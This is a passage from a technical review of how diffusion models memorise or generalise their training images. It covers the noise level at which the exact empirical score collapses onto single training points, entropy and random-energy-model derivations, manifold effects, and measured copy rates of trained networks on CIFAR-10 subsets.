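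Noise with σ = 2.25 is 4.5 times as strong as the variation in the pixels, yet the formula still identifies the source. The reason is that it combines evidence from all 3,072 pixel values. Let y₁ be the source and yⱼ another training image at distance r from it. The logarithm of their weight ratio is

ln(wⱼ/w₁) = z·(yⱼ − y₁)/σ − r²/2σ²,

which is normally distributed with mean −r²/2σ² and standard deviation r/σ. For an unrelated image at r = 39 and σ = 2.25, the mean is −150 and the standard deviation is 17. Such an image practically never gets a noticeable weight, so only unusually similar images can compete with the source.

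From this distribution, Dodson and colleagues derive bounds on both sides. To guarantee that the source has a weight of at least q with probability at least 1 − δ, they require that all the other images have low weight at the same time. This holds if σ is at most r₁/b, where r₁ is the distance from the source to the nearest other training image and

b = s + √(s² + 2 ln(nq/(1 − q))).

Here s is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ/n. For n = 1,000, q = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, b is about 9.8. Over a random sample of 20 images, the average guaranteed threshold was σ = 2.25, which implies an average r₁ of about 22. The measured curve reaches 0.95 at almost the same noise level, so the bound is nearly tight. The bound changes slowly with the size of the dataset. For 50,000 images, b is 11.8, although r₁ also shrinks because a larger set contains closer neighbours.

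The bound in the other direction gives a noise level at which several neighbours share the weight, keeping the source's weight below 0.6 with probability 0.95. This threshold averaged σ = 22.54. The bound is very loose because the proof requires every neighbour in a chosen group to have enough weight at once. At that noise level, a typical unrelated image has about a fifth of the source's weight, so with 999 other images the source usually holds less than 1% of the total, far below 0.6.

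Under EDM's distribution of noise levels, about 95% of training draws have σ below 2.25. For a training set of 1,000 images, the exact minimiser therefore returns almost exactly the source image on the great majority of training inputs. The true denoiser would still return a blurred image at σ = 2.

### How early the exact field points to one image

Bertrand and colleagues examined the same concentration in flow matching, using training sets of 50,000 points. They drew 256 pairs of a noise vector z and a training point y, and computed the exact velocity at ty + (1 − t)z. They measured the cosine of the angle between this velocity and y − z, the direction from z to y. A cosine of 1 means the two directions coincide.

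On CIFAR-10, the histograms of the cosines concentrate near 1 before t = 0.2, which corresponds to σ = 4. On two-moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane, they do so much later, at intermediate to large t. Its 50,000 points lie in a small area, so each has many close neighbours, and the noise must become very weak before one of them dominates.

Dodson and colleagues prove a lower bound on the cosine in two steps. First, if the source's weight is at least 1 − ε, the distance from the denoiser's output to the source is at most ε times the largest distance between two training images. Second, the noise gives y − z a length of at least roughly √d, so in high dimensions a given error in the denoiser changes the velocity's direction only slightly. For the full CIFAR-10 training set at t = 0.4, or σ = 1.5, the bound averages 0.940 and holds with an average probability of 0.941.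 The histograms show stronger alignment than this at values of t below 0.4.

The second step also means that the cosine can be high without collapse, because both directions contain the same noise vector whatever the denoiser returns. If pixel values have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, a denoiser that always returned the dataset mean would have a cosine of about 0.89 at t = 0 and 0.83 at t = 0.2. With a cosine of 0.99 at t = 0.2, the denoiser's output could still be at a distance of about 7 from the training image. This is much less than the distance of 39 between unrelated images, so the histograms show that the exact field has largely settled on one image, but not that the denoiser already returns an exact copy.

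To isolate the effect of dimension, Bertrand and colleagues repeated the measurement on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, at several resolutions. They counted how many of the 256 cosines exceeded 0.9 at each t. At higher resolutions, the share rose to 100% more abruptly. If the pixels vary about as much as in CIFAR-10, a cosine of 0.9 is easy to reach, so exceeding it does not mark full collapse. The trend with resolution still agrees with the formula for the weight ratio. Doubling the height and width of two pictures gives four times as many pixel differences and roughly doubles the distance between them. At the same σ, the average log-ratio of their weights becomes four times as large, while its standard deviation only doubles.

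## The critical time at which sampling collapses onto a training point

In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) calculated the critical noise level σ_c at which the posterior weights shift from many training points to a single one when n and d are both very large. In that limit the shift, which they call collapse, becomes a sharp threshold. A trajectory that follows the empirical score can still end at many different training points until the noise falls below σ_c, after which its destination is fixed.

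The paper gives its results as times t of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, where σ² = e^(2t) − 1 and sampling runs from large t to small t.

### Speciation: commitment to a class

Before a trajectory commits to one training image, it commits to a class of images. Suppose that the training set contains horses and cars, and that the difference between the two classes accounts for most of the variance Λ along the first principal component. At time t, the data contribute a variance of Λe^(−2t) in this direction and the noise contributes 1 − e^(−2t). While the noise is much stronger, the two classes overlap and a trajectory can still end in either. Biroli and colleagues call the moment of commitment speciation and place it at

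Λe^(−2t_S) = 1.

The criterion is meant for large Λ. The noise variance at t_S is then close to 1, so the data and noise variances are nearly equal and σ ≈ √Λ. Setting them exactly equal gives σ = √Λ for any Λ. For the training points −1 and +1, which have Λ = 1, this is the split at σ = 1 described earlier.

To test the criterion, they ran a trajectory down to time t, copied it, and continued the two clones with independent noise. The clones should end in the same class half the time if the class is still undecided at t, and always if it is already decided. On five image datasets with two classes each, the share of matching pairs rose from one half to one around the predicted t_S. The predicted times correspond to noise levels between 1.4 and 7.7 in the paper's units.

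### Collapse as a covering problem

In high dimensions, the noise vector σz nearly always has a length close to σ√d. For d = 3,072 and σ = 1, the length is 55.4, give or take 0.7. The noisy copies of a training point therefore lie near the surface of a ball of radius σ√d around it, and the whole training set gives n such balls. Typical draws from the noised true distribution fill a region that doesn't depend on the training set. If the balls are large enough to cover this region, a typical noisy point lies in many of them and could have come from many training points. If the balls are too small, they leave gaps, and each noisy training point lies in only one ball.

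Entropy turns this picture into an equation. A density p has entropy −∫ p log p, where log is the natural logarithm, and in high dimensions its typical draws fill a volume of about e raised to the entropy. A single Gaussian ball has entropy (d/2) log(2πeσ²). Write h(σ) for the entropy of the noised true distribution. The total volume of n separate balls equals the volume of the region when

log n + (d/2) log(2πeσ²) = h(σ).

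Biroli and colleagues call the left side minus the right side, divided by d, the excess entropy density. At large σ the noise determines nearly all of h(σ), so the excess is close to (log n)/d, which is positive. As σ goes to zero, the balls shrink to points while the region keeps a finite volume, so the excess falls without bound, crossing zero at σ_c.

Equal volumes don't guarantee full coverage, because randomly placed balls overlap and leave gaps. If the balls together have R times the volume of the region, a random point in the region lies outside all of them with probability about e^(−R), which is 37% for R = 1 and 0.005% for R = 10. Ten times as much data would therefore close nearly all the gaps, and in high dimensions a tenfold change in n hardly moves σ_c.

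For isotropic Gaussian data, with variance s² in every direction, the comparison needs only two radii. The noised truth has variance s² + σ² in each dimension, so its typical points lie at a distance of √(d(s² + σ²)) from the centre. Each ball has radius σ√d. Volume grows as the radius to the power d, so covering the region takes ((s² + σ²)/σ²)^(d/2) balls. Setting this number equal to n gives

n = (1 + s²/σ_c²)^(d/2),

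and solving for σ_c gives

σ_c² = s²/(n^(2/d) − 1).

Since t = ½ log(1 + σ²), the critical time is

t_C = ½ log(1 + s²/(n^(2/d) − 1)).

### The random energy model

The same threshold follows from the posterior weights at a single noisy point x = y₁ + σz. The empirical density at x is proportional to Z₁ + Z_rest, where Z₁ is the term of the source y₁ and Z_rest is the sum over all other training points:

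Z₁ = exp(−‖z‖²/2) ≈ e^(−d/2),

Z_rest = Σ exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²), summed over i ≥ 2.

The weight of the source is Z₁/(Z₁ + Z_rest), so collapse means that Z₁ is much larger than Z_rest.

For isotropic Gaussian data it is easy to average Z_rest over random draws of the other training points. A Gaussian integral gives, for each of them,

(1 + s²/σ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x‖²/2(s² + σ²)).

Because ‖x‖² is close to d(s² + σ²), the second factor is about e^(−d/2), as is Z₁. The average of Z_rest is therefore about n(1 + s²/σ²)^(−d/2) times Z₁, and this estimate equals Z₁ at the σ_c found from the volumes.

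However, the average of such a sum can be far from its typical value. Each term is the exponential of a number of order d, so training points extremely close to x could raise the average enormously even if they are so rare that no real training set contains one. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) notes that replacing the sum with its average works only at high noise. Biroli and colleagues address this problem with the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1980 as a simple model of glass.

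In Derrida's model, a system has a huge number of states, each with an independent random energy E. At temperature T, the system is in a given state with probability proportional to e^(−E/T). In diffusion, the training points correspond to the states, ‖x − yᵢ‖²/2 to the energy of yᵢ, and σ² to the temperature, so the probabilities are the posterior weights.

We can solve the model by grouping the training points by their distance from x. Closer points have larger terms but are exponentially rarer. Points at a distance of about σ√d, the same as the source's, contribute most to the average of Z_rest. Up to factors that matter little in high dimensions, the expected number of such points is n(1 + s²/σ²)^(−d/2).

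Above σ_c, this number is exponentially large, so the training set contains the points that dominate the average. Z_rest is therefore close to its average, and the source is one of many candidates. At σ_c, the expected number falls to about one. Below σ_c, the training set contains no such points. Most of Z_rest then comes from the few other points closest to x, which are all farther from x than the source, so Z_rest is exponentially smaller than Z₁.

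Physicists call this change condensation. The probability is spread over an enormous number of molecular arrangements in a liquid, but concentrated around a few low-energy arrangements in an ideal glass. Biroli and colleagues identify collapse with this transition, where the training points correspond to the low-energy arrangements. According to *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023), Lucibello and Mézard had derived the critical time for a related problem, in which memory networks recall stored patterns from noisy versions.

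A noisy version of a new image has no source in the training set, so the term Z₁ is missing. The weights still condense at σ_c, but onto a small group of training points, not necessarily a single one. The noise must fall further before the nearest point clearly outweighs the next nearest points. This may partly explain why, in the CIFAR-10 measurements of Dodson and colleagues, the exact denoiser identified the source of a noisy training image at one noise level but turned nearly all noisy new images into copies only at a much lower one.

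The calculation also covers data in two Gaussian clusters, each with variance s². Training points in the other cluster are too far from x to contribute significantly. Excluding them halves the number of relevant points, but only (log n)/d matters in the limit, so the formula for σ_c is unchanged.

### Numbers for isotropic data

For s = 1, n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, n^(2/d) is 1.00707, which gives σ_c ≈ 11.9 and t_C ≈ 2.48. The noise is almost twelve times as strong as the data in every dimension. An image at this noise level would look like static, but the exact score already leads to one particular training point.

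At σ_c, a noisy point is typically 659 away from its source and 664 away from any other training point. The distances to the other points have a standard deviation of only about 1, so the source is about 4.7 standard deviations closer than average, which is roughly as close as the nearest of 50,000 independent draws would be. Variation in the length of the noise vector shifts all these distances together, so it doesn't hide the difference.

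When log n is much smaller than d, the formula simplifies to σ_c ≈ s√(d/(2 log n)), so σ_c falls very slowly as n grows. Increasing the training set from 50,000 to 500,000 points would lower σ_c only from 11.9 to 10.8, and a billion points would lower it to 8.6. The table gives σ_c and t_C for 50,000 points, and the number of points needed to lower σ_c to 0.1, all with s = 1.

| d | σ_c for n = 50,000 | t_C for n = 50,000 | Training points needed for σ_c = 0.1 |
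|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.82 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 1.92 | 10¹⁰⁰² |
| 3,072 | 11.9 | 2.48 | 10³⁰⁷⁹ |

Biroli and colleagues call this a curse of dimensionality, because keeping σ_c at a fixed low level requires a training set that grows exponentially with d. Extra data can at most lower σ_c to a level where the remaining noise is too faint to matter.

Speciation usually comes before collapse in sampling. Suppose that the 3,072-dimensional data form two clusters with s = 1, centred at +m and −m, where every coordinate of m is 1 or −1. Then Λ is 3,073 and speciation happens at σ ≈ 55. Between this noise level and collapse at σ ≈ 11.9, the class of the sample is settled but its final training point is not. Biroli and colleagues prove that speciation comes first for large d with (log n)/d held fixed. When log n is small compared with d, both noise levels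 grow like √d, and the order depends on how far apart the clusters are. With 50,000 points, speciation comes first if the coordinates of m are larger in magnitude than about 0.22 s.

The sharp threshold also exists only in the limit. In the isotropic example, the source has more than half of the weight for about 5% of noisy training points at σ = 17, for slightly more than half of them at σ = 11.9, and for about 95% at σ = 9. The width of this transition relative to σ_c depends mainly on log n, which is only 10.8 for 50,000 points, so a higher dimension alone would not make it much narrower.

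The empirical score can be inaccurate even above σ_c. Biroli and colleagues show that the empirical and true densities agree in the limit to leading order in d, which allows errors that matter at finite n. For s = 1, σ = 1 and d = 100, the collapse threshold is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, training points, but estimating the density with a relative standard deviation of 10% takes about 5 × 10²² points, as calculated earlier.

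Photographs are far from isotropic. For 1,000 images and EDM's data scale of s = 0.5, the formula gives σ_c ≈ 7.4, but the largest posterior weight on CIFAR-10 reached an average of 0.95 only near σ = 2.25. The gradual transition explains part of the difference. Correlations between pixels lower σ_c and explain much of the rest.

### Collapse as successful decoding

Information theory gives a shorter statement of the criterion. The mutual information I between the clean point y and the noisy point x measures how much x tells an observer about y. With Gaussian noise, it is the entropy of x minus the entropy of the noise:

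I(y; x) = h(σ) − (d/2) log(2πeσ²).

Substituting this into the volume equation gives I(y; x) = log n. The exact score collapses when the mutual information between clean and noisy data exceeds log n, the information needed to identify one of n equally likely training points.

For isotropic Gaussian data, I = (d/2) log(1 + s²/σ²). Picking out one of 50,000 images takes 15.6 bits. At σ = 11.9, the 3,072 noisy values together supply that much information, at about 0.005 bits each.

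*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) compares this collapse to decoding a message sent over a noisy channel. The training points are the codewords, the noise is the channel, and the posterior weights are the probabilities the receiver assigns to each codeword. Identifying the codeword is the goal in communication, but in a diffusion model it means that the denoiser returns a training image.

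A standard result, Fano's inequality, proves half of the criterion. If p is the probability of guessing the source wrongly and H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with that probability, then

H(p) + p log(n − 1) ≥ log n − I.

When p goes to zero, the left side does too, so reliable identification requires I ≥ log n. The inequality doesn't imply that identification succeeds when I exceeds log n.

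Hunt and colleagues prove the other half with the random energy model. In the limit of large log n, the average entropy of the posterior weights is log n − I when this is positive, and zero otherwise. The result holds for noisy training images and noisy new ones, and also for denoisers in which each pixel depends on only a small patch of the image.

The entropy shows how many training points share the weight, which is roughly n·e^(−I). In the isotropic example with 50,000 points:

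| σ | Mutual information I (log n = 10.8) | Training points sharing the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 | 27,000 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 1,100 |
| 15 | 6.8 | 55 |
| 11.9 | 10.8 | 1 |

Biroli and colleagues describe their derivation as having the rigour of theoretical physics. They calculated the Gaussian case in detail and used a volume argument to extend the entropy criterion to other distributions. Hunt and colleagues present their theorem as a proof of the general claim. It assumes that the training points are independent draws, that the energies follow a regular large-deviation law, and that the information in a noisy image varies little from one image to the next. The corrections are of order (log log n)/(log n), which is 0.22 for 50,000 points, so the threshold is only approximate for training sets of realistic size.

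Hunt and colleagues also give a criterion for a single noisy image x, which doesn't need the last of these assumptions. It replaces I with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much x changes the probabilities of the possible clean images. Averaged over all x, this divergence is the mutual information. Some images therefore collapse at higher noise than others. For example, a photograph with strong contrast stands out from the noise more clearly than a picture of fog.

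Other papers apply the same approach to different kinds of diffusion model. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a collapse time for data made of discrete symbols, and *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) does so for models that generate several types of data together.

### Tests on overfitted networks

The theory describes the exact empirical score, so Biroli and colleagues tested it on deliberately overfitted networks. They trained a network with 25.7 million weights for 350,000 steps on very small sets of images. They kept the sets small because, with more images, the network could not have represented the steep exact score at low noise, and sampling would not have collapsed onto a training point.

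| Dataset | Images | d | n | Passes over the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet16 | Lesser pandas and seashores, 16 × 16 pixels | 768 | 2,000 | 22,400 |
| ImageNet32 | The same classes, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 2,000 | 22,400 |
| LSUN | Churches and conference rooms, 64 × 64 pixels | 12,288 | 200 | 112,000 |

One test repeated the cloning experiment and measured how often both clones ended at the same training image. With the exact score, an SDE sampler reverses the noising process, so a trajectory at x ends at yᵢ with probability wᵢ(x; σ). The probability that two clones end at the same image is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over x. This probability is close to 1/n when the weights are equal and reaches 1 after collapse. In the experiments, the share of matching pairs rose from about zero to one as the cloning time moved towards the clean data.

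Biroli and colleagues also tracked the nearest training image during sampling. It changed at almost every step early on, then stayed the same from some later step until the end. They recorded the time of the last change for thousands of generated images and averaged these times to estimate the collapse time. When they cloned trajectories at that average time, about 60% of the pairs ended at the same training image on all three datasets, so the two methods give similar collapse times.

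They compared these estimates with the excess entropy, calculated from the training images without using the network. Because the true entropy h(σ) of photographs is unknown, they used the entropy of the noised training set instead, estimated by averaging −log p̂ over 400,000 noisy training images drawn at each time. The resulting excess entropy is positive at high noise and falls to zero as the noise decreases. They took the largest time at which it is zero as the predicted collapse time. In their plots, this time is close to both estimates from the networks.

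The substitution changes what the comparison tests. The entropy of the noised training set is the entropy of n separate balls minus the remaining uncertainty about the source, so the empirical excess entropy, multiplied by d, is exactly the average entropy of the posterior weights. It can't become negative, and it is practically zero once the weights have collapsed. The agreement shows that sampling with the overfitted networks settles on a training image at about the noise level where the exact weights collapse. It doesn't test whether the entropy of the true distribution predicts that level. Biroli and colleagues tested this on Gaussian mixtures, whose true entropy they know. With 20,000 training points and several values of d, the measured curves and collapse times matched the formula well.

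Biroli and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on 40,000 LSUN images, and it generated new images instead of copies. The collapse formula can't explain this change, because going from 200 to 40,000 images only doubles log n, which lowers σ_c by a factor of about 1.4 for isotropic data. The network produced new images because it had not learned the exact score at low noise. Biroli and colleagues suggest extending the volume argument to such networks by replacing the true entropy with the entropy of the learned distribution, but they don't test this.

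## How the structure of the data moves the critical time

The isotropic calculation assumes that the data vary equally in all d directions, so the number of training points needed to keep σ_c low grows exponentially with d. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the data don't vary equally in all directions, and most points in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 look like static. If images vary in only a few dozen directions, the exponent might be small enough for real training sets to keep σ_c low.

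### Gaussian data with unequal variances

Suppose that the data are Gaussian and that their covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, the variances along the principal directions. The coordinates along these directions are independent, and so are the noise components. The mutual information between the clean and the noisy point is therefore a sum of one-dimensional terms, and collapse happens where the sum equals log n:

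½ Σᵢ log(1 + λᵢ/σ_c²) = log n.

A direction with λ much larger than σ² contributes about log(√λ/σ), roughly the logarithm of the number of positions that an observer could tell apart along it. If λ is much smaller than σ², the contribution is only about λ/2σ². Directions without variance contribute nothing, so data in a k-dimensional subspace, with variance s² in each of its directions, follow the isotropic formula with k in place of d:

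σ_c² = s²/(n^(2/k) − 1).

*Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* derives the same result in Ornstein–Uhlenbeck time. For n = 50,000 and s = 1, σ_c falls from 11.9 at 3,072 dimensions to 0.97 at 30.

This comparison reduces the total variance as well as the number of directions. Pixel values have a fixed range, so images that vary in fewer directions can vary more in each of them. If the total variance stays at 3,072, each of 30 directions has a variance of about 102, and σ_c is 9.8.

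| k | σ_c for n = 50,000, variance 1 per direction | σ_c for n = 50,000, total variance 3,072 | Training points needed for σ_c = 0.1, variance 1 per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 10³⁰⁷⁹ |
| 100 | 2.0 | 11.3 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 30 | 0.97 | 9.8 | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | 0.36 | 6.3 | 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 0.12 | 2.9 | 10⁵ |

When k is well above 2 log n (about 22 here), the formula reduces to σ_c² ≈ T/(2 log n), where T is the total variance. This does not depend on the number of directions, so the third column hardly changes at first. Concentrating a fixed amount of variance in fewer directions lowers σ_c substantially only once k falls to a few dozen.

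The covariance of photographs is concentrated enough to lower σ_c only slightly. According to Hunt and colleagues, the power in natural images falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, so the i-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to 1/i. With 3,072 eigenvalues and CIFAR-10's total variance of 768, the condition gives σ_c ≈ 5.5 for 50,000 images, compared with 6.0 if the eigenvalues were equal. Lowering σ_c to 0.1 would take about 10¹⁴⁸⁰ images.

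For real images these values are upper limits. Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the largest mutual information between clean and noisy data, so any further structure can only lower σ_c. Correlations also make the distances between images more uneven, so some training images have unusually close neighbours. The noise must then fall further before one of them has nearly all the weight.

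### Data on a hidden surface

Data can also lie on a curved surface that has few dimensions but extends into many directions of the surrounding space. The covariance then overstates how freely the data vary. Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Diffusion under the Manifold Hypothesis*, studied such data with the hidden manifold model. It draws k independent standard normal numbers z, mixes them with a random d × k matrix F, and applies the same function φ to every coordinate:

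y = φ(Fz/√k).

If φ is the identity, the data fill a flat k-dimensional subspace. Each of the d coordinates has a variance of about 1, so this is the case of fixed total variance, and σ_c² = (d/k)/(n^(2/k) − 1). If φ is a function such as tanh, the surface is curved. For that case, Achilli and colleagues used the replica method, a physics technique for averaging the logarithm of a random sum, and solved the resulting equations numerically. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* treats the same case with an exact formula from the theory of generalised linear models.

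In the plots of Achilli and colleagues, σ_c² falls exponentially as (log n)/k grows, on both flat and curved surfaces. They conclude that highly structured data escape the curse of dimensionality. The number of training points needed is still exponential, but in k instead of d, which is a great improvement. Even so, with 30 dimensions of unit variance, bringing σ_c down to 0.1 would require 10³⁰ points.

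They also found that training points begin to attract trajectories before collapse. In the flat case, with variance λ in each hidden direction, this onset happens at the noise level where

log(1 + λ/σ²) + λ/(λ + σ²) = (2 log n)/k.

The condition for collapse is the same but without the second term. For k = 30, λ = 1 and n = 50,000, the onset is at σ ≈ 1.44 and collapse at 0.97. Between these levels, a trajectory that came unusually close to a training point would stay near it, but typical trajectories are about σ√d away and continue past it. The region of attraction around the point grows as the noise falls, and at σ_c it reaches the typical trajectories.

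Achilli and colleagues then looked for the best noise level at which to stop sampling with the empirical score. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the noised training set, and it was always lowest at a noise level below σ_c. By this measure, the best achievable output is training points with a little noise added. As in the counterexample of Li and colleagues, the measure doesn't penalise copying.

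### Losing directions one at a time

A sampler could lose some of its freedom to vary before it settles on a single training point. Ventura, Achilli and Silvestri (2024), in *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps*, provide a way to detect this using the Jacobian of the score, the matrix that describes how the score changes after a small step in each direction. For Gaussian data and the true score, the Jacobian's eigenvalue along a direction with variance λ is −1/(λ + σ²), which becomes −1/σ² when the direction has no variance.

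At low noise, the second value is much larger in magnitude, so the score pulls a point back much more strongly after a step off the surface than after a step along it. Sorting the eigenvalues by magnitude reveals a gap, and the number of eigenvalues below the gap is the dimension of the surface. Ventura and colleagues find three phases during sampling. At first, the surface has no visible effect on the score. Then the sampler spreads points along the surface according to the data distribution. Finally, the score becomes perpendicular to the surface and pushes the points onto it.

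In *Losing dimensions*, Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the empirical score. They used 1,000 training points in 30 dimensions, only seven of which have any variance: two have variance 1 and five have variance 0.3. As the noise falls, a gap first separates the two widest directions from the rest, and then another separates all seven from the other 23. The true score would produce the same sequence. At still lower noise, the second gap closes and a new one leaves only five free directions. By then, the pull along the two widest directions is about as strong as the pull towards the surface. Eventually no free directions remain and every training point is isolated. A network trained on 500 points also lost the two widest directions first.

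To explain the order, consider the exponents in the posterior weights at a fixed point x. Dropping the part that all training points share leaves (x·yᵢ − ‖yᵢ‖²/2)/σ². Across random training points from a Gaussian, this quantity has variance

(Σⱼ xⱼ²λⱼ + ½ Σⱼ λⱼ²)/σ⁴.

When log n is small compared with d, the random energy model condenses once this variance reaches 2 log n. A step away from the centre along a wide direction increases the first sum more than an equal step along a narrow one. The weights therefore condense at a higher noise level after a step along the wide direction, and the score loses its freedom along that direction sooner. *Losing dimensions* extends this to a prediction for the whole spectrum, using a heuristic argument that assumes the score's errors at two nearby points are independent. The analysis describes the score around one location and doesn't follow trajectories.

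The same paper measured the learned dimension of DDPM networks trained on subsets of five image collections, including CIFAR-10 and LSUN churches. It used one of the lowest noise levels, with σ below 0.02. The dimension was stable for training sets of around 10,000 images, declined gradually as the sets shrank from 10,000 to 1,000, and approached zero for smaller sets. In the middle range, generated images looked foggy and less saturated, although faces didn't show this clearly.

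This gradual decline is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears. At such low noise, the exact empirical score would have collapsed completely for all these training sets, giving a dimension of zero. The decline shows that the networks come closer to the exact score as the training set shrinks, but not whether they lose wide directions before narrow ones, which was tested only on artificial data.

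### Memorisation as a dimension that is too low

In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) define memorisation by dimension instead of distance to a training image. The local intrinsic dimension of a surface at a point is the number of independent directions in which one can move from that point while staying on the surface. A model has memorised a point x through overfitting if the surface it learns has a lower dimension at x than the true data surface does. When the model reproduces x only as an exact copy, its learned surface has dimension zero there.

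This definition also covers partial copying. Stable Diffusion can reproduce the layout of a training picture while varying its colours and textures. Distance tests miss such images, but the images still meet the definition because the model's output can vary in too few directions around them.

Ross and colleagues also describe data-driven memorisation, where the true dimension is low and the model has learned it correctly. A prompt that names a famous artwork, such as "The Great Wave off Kanagawa", leaves few possible images. Conditioning on a prompt can never raise the true local dimension, because it only adds constraints. Simple images and repeated training points also have low dimension. Comparing the model's likelihood on training and test data can't detect these cases. Fixing them requires changing the data or the sampling procedure, because better generalisation doesn't help.

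In experiments, estimates of the learned dimension predicted memorisation on data ranging from two-dimensional examples to Stable Diffusion. The estimates don't require a search through the training set, which is useful for models trained on billions of images. However, a low learned dimension alone can't show whether the model overfitted or the image was simple, since the true dimension is usually unknown. The definition also assumes that the learned surface lies close to the true one, so the two dimensions are not comparable when a model fits badly.

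### Discrete data and altered forward processes

Collapse also occurs in discrete data, which need not lie on a smooth surface. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* studies lists of variables that are each +1 or −1, with random flips instead of Gaussian noise. The training data have two classes, one leaning towards +1 and the other towards −1. Each step multiplies a variable's correlation with its original value by θ, and speciation happens at the time t when θ^(2t)Λ = 1, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix with its diagonal removed. Collapse is again the condensation of the random energy model. Experiments with trained models tested speciation on black-and-white handwritten digits and collapse on film tags from the MovieLens database.

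The decoding argument lets us calculate how much noise this involves. With 50,000 training points, each made of 1,000 independent variables equally likely to be +1 or −1, identifying one point takes 15.6 bits, or 0.0156 bits per variable. The noisy data provide this much information when the noise has flipped about 43% of the variables, compared with 50% for pure noise.

Changing the forward process can change the speciation time without necessarily changing the collapse time. In *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance*, Lu and Tang (2026) replace the usual drift −X with −(I + Q)UX. The symmetric matrix U determines the final Gaussian distribution, and the antisymmetric matrix Q makes the data circulate as they approach it. A suitable Q shortens the speciation time. Lu and Tang argue that the collapse time stays the same because Q doesn't change the trace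 of the drift matrix, which determines how fast volumes contract. Their simulations of Gaussian mixtures agree. They also report that in *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models*, the collapse time stays nearly constant as the coupling between the noising of different data types changes.

The invariance is exact when U is a multiple of the identity, since rotating the data within isotropic noise does not change the information. With unequal rates, the trace alone does not determine t_C. Suppose that the data are Gaussian with covariance U⁻¹, that half of the directions relax at rate 0.1 and half at rate 1.9, and that log n = 0.1d. Setting the mutual information equal to log n gives t_C ≈ 5.5. A fast rotation that mixes each slow direction with a fast one makes them all relax at rate 1, which lowers t_C to about 0.85 without changing the trace.

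### The exact score on real images

Sampling with the exact score adds no new content below σ_c, so it can produce new, clean images only if σ_c is low enough for the remaining noise to be negligible. Dodson and colleagues measured the collapse for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ ≈ 2.25, which is far above that level.

Even if the data lay on a low-dimensional surface, no realistic amount of extra data would close this gap. The formula for 30 directions, scaled to give σ_c = 2.25 at 1,000 images, gives about 1.7 at 50,000 and reaches 0.1 only at about 10³⁷. Images might have fewer than 30 effective dimensions, but Li and colleagues obtained noisy copies from the exact score of CIFAR-10, which does not suggest that ordinary training sets are large enough. Hunt and colleagues review work on the question and conclude that the exact score fails to generalise on datasets of realistic dimension, although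 several theories had suggested that low-dimensional structure might make it generalise.

Low dimension may still help networks that learn the score only approximately. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* proves that a coarse score can capture the geometry of a k-dimensional surface with an error that falls nearly as 1/n. The error in estimating the density of the data on that surface falls only as n^(−1/k). A network could therefore learn where plausible images lie long before it has enough data to learn how often each kind occurs, provided it doesn't fit the exact score at low noise.

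## From copying to new images as the training set grows

Sampling with the exact empirical score copies training images at any realistic training set size n. Trained networks also copy small training sets, but they begin to produce new images when trained on larger ones. In 2023 Yoon and colleagues attributed this change to a failure to memorise, which occurs when the training set is large and the network comparatively narrow. They also suggested that it can happen class by class, so one model might copy training images of some classes and generate new images of others.

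### The largest training set that a network copies

Gu and colleagues quantified the transition as the largest training set size at which at least 90% of the generated images are copies, for a given kind of data, network and training procedure. They trained separate networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, measured each network's copy rate, and interpolated to find the size at which the rate crosses 90%.

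| Image size | Network | Largest set with 90% copies |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | standard | about 1,000 |
| 16 × 16 | standard | slightly over 4,000 |
| 8 × 8 | standard | about 8,000 |
| 32 × 32 | 2.5 times as wide | about 5,000 |
| 32 × 32 | 6 times as many blocks per resolution | 1,000 to 2,000 |

Smaller images and wider networks make copying easier, but depth helps much less. The limit rises as the number of blocks per resolution goes from two to six, then falls as more are added. The variety of the images has only a slight effect. Training on one CIFAR-10 class instead of ten raises the limit, and mixing in dogs from ImageNet, which cover 123 breeds and other subclasses, lowers it.

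Some design choices affect copying more than size does. On the same 1,000 images, a DDPM++ network had a copy rate above 90%, while an NCSN++ network had a rate of about 45%. Both are U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink the image in stages, enlarge it again, and pass details across through skip connections. A DDPM++ network with a single skip connection still copied more than 90% of the time, as long as that connection was at the full 32 × 32 resolution.

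Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, made little difference at ordinary strengths. But at a strength of 0.05, it cut the copy rate from 92% to 14% with 1,000 images, and from 61% to 0.03% with 2,000.

Surprisingly, random labels increased copying. Gu and colleagues gave each of 5,000 training images a random label and trained the network to generate images for a given label. The copy rate rose from about 10% when all images shared one label to over 90% with 1,000 random labels. This may be because the empirical score for a given label averages only over the training images with that label, about five in this case.

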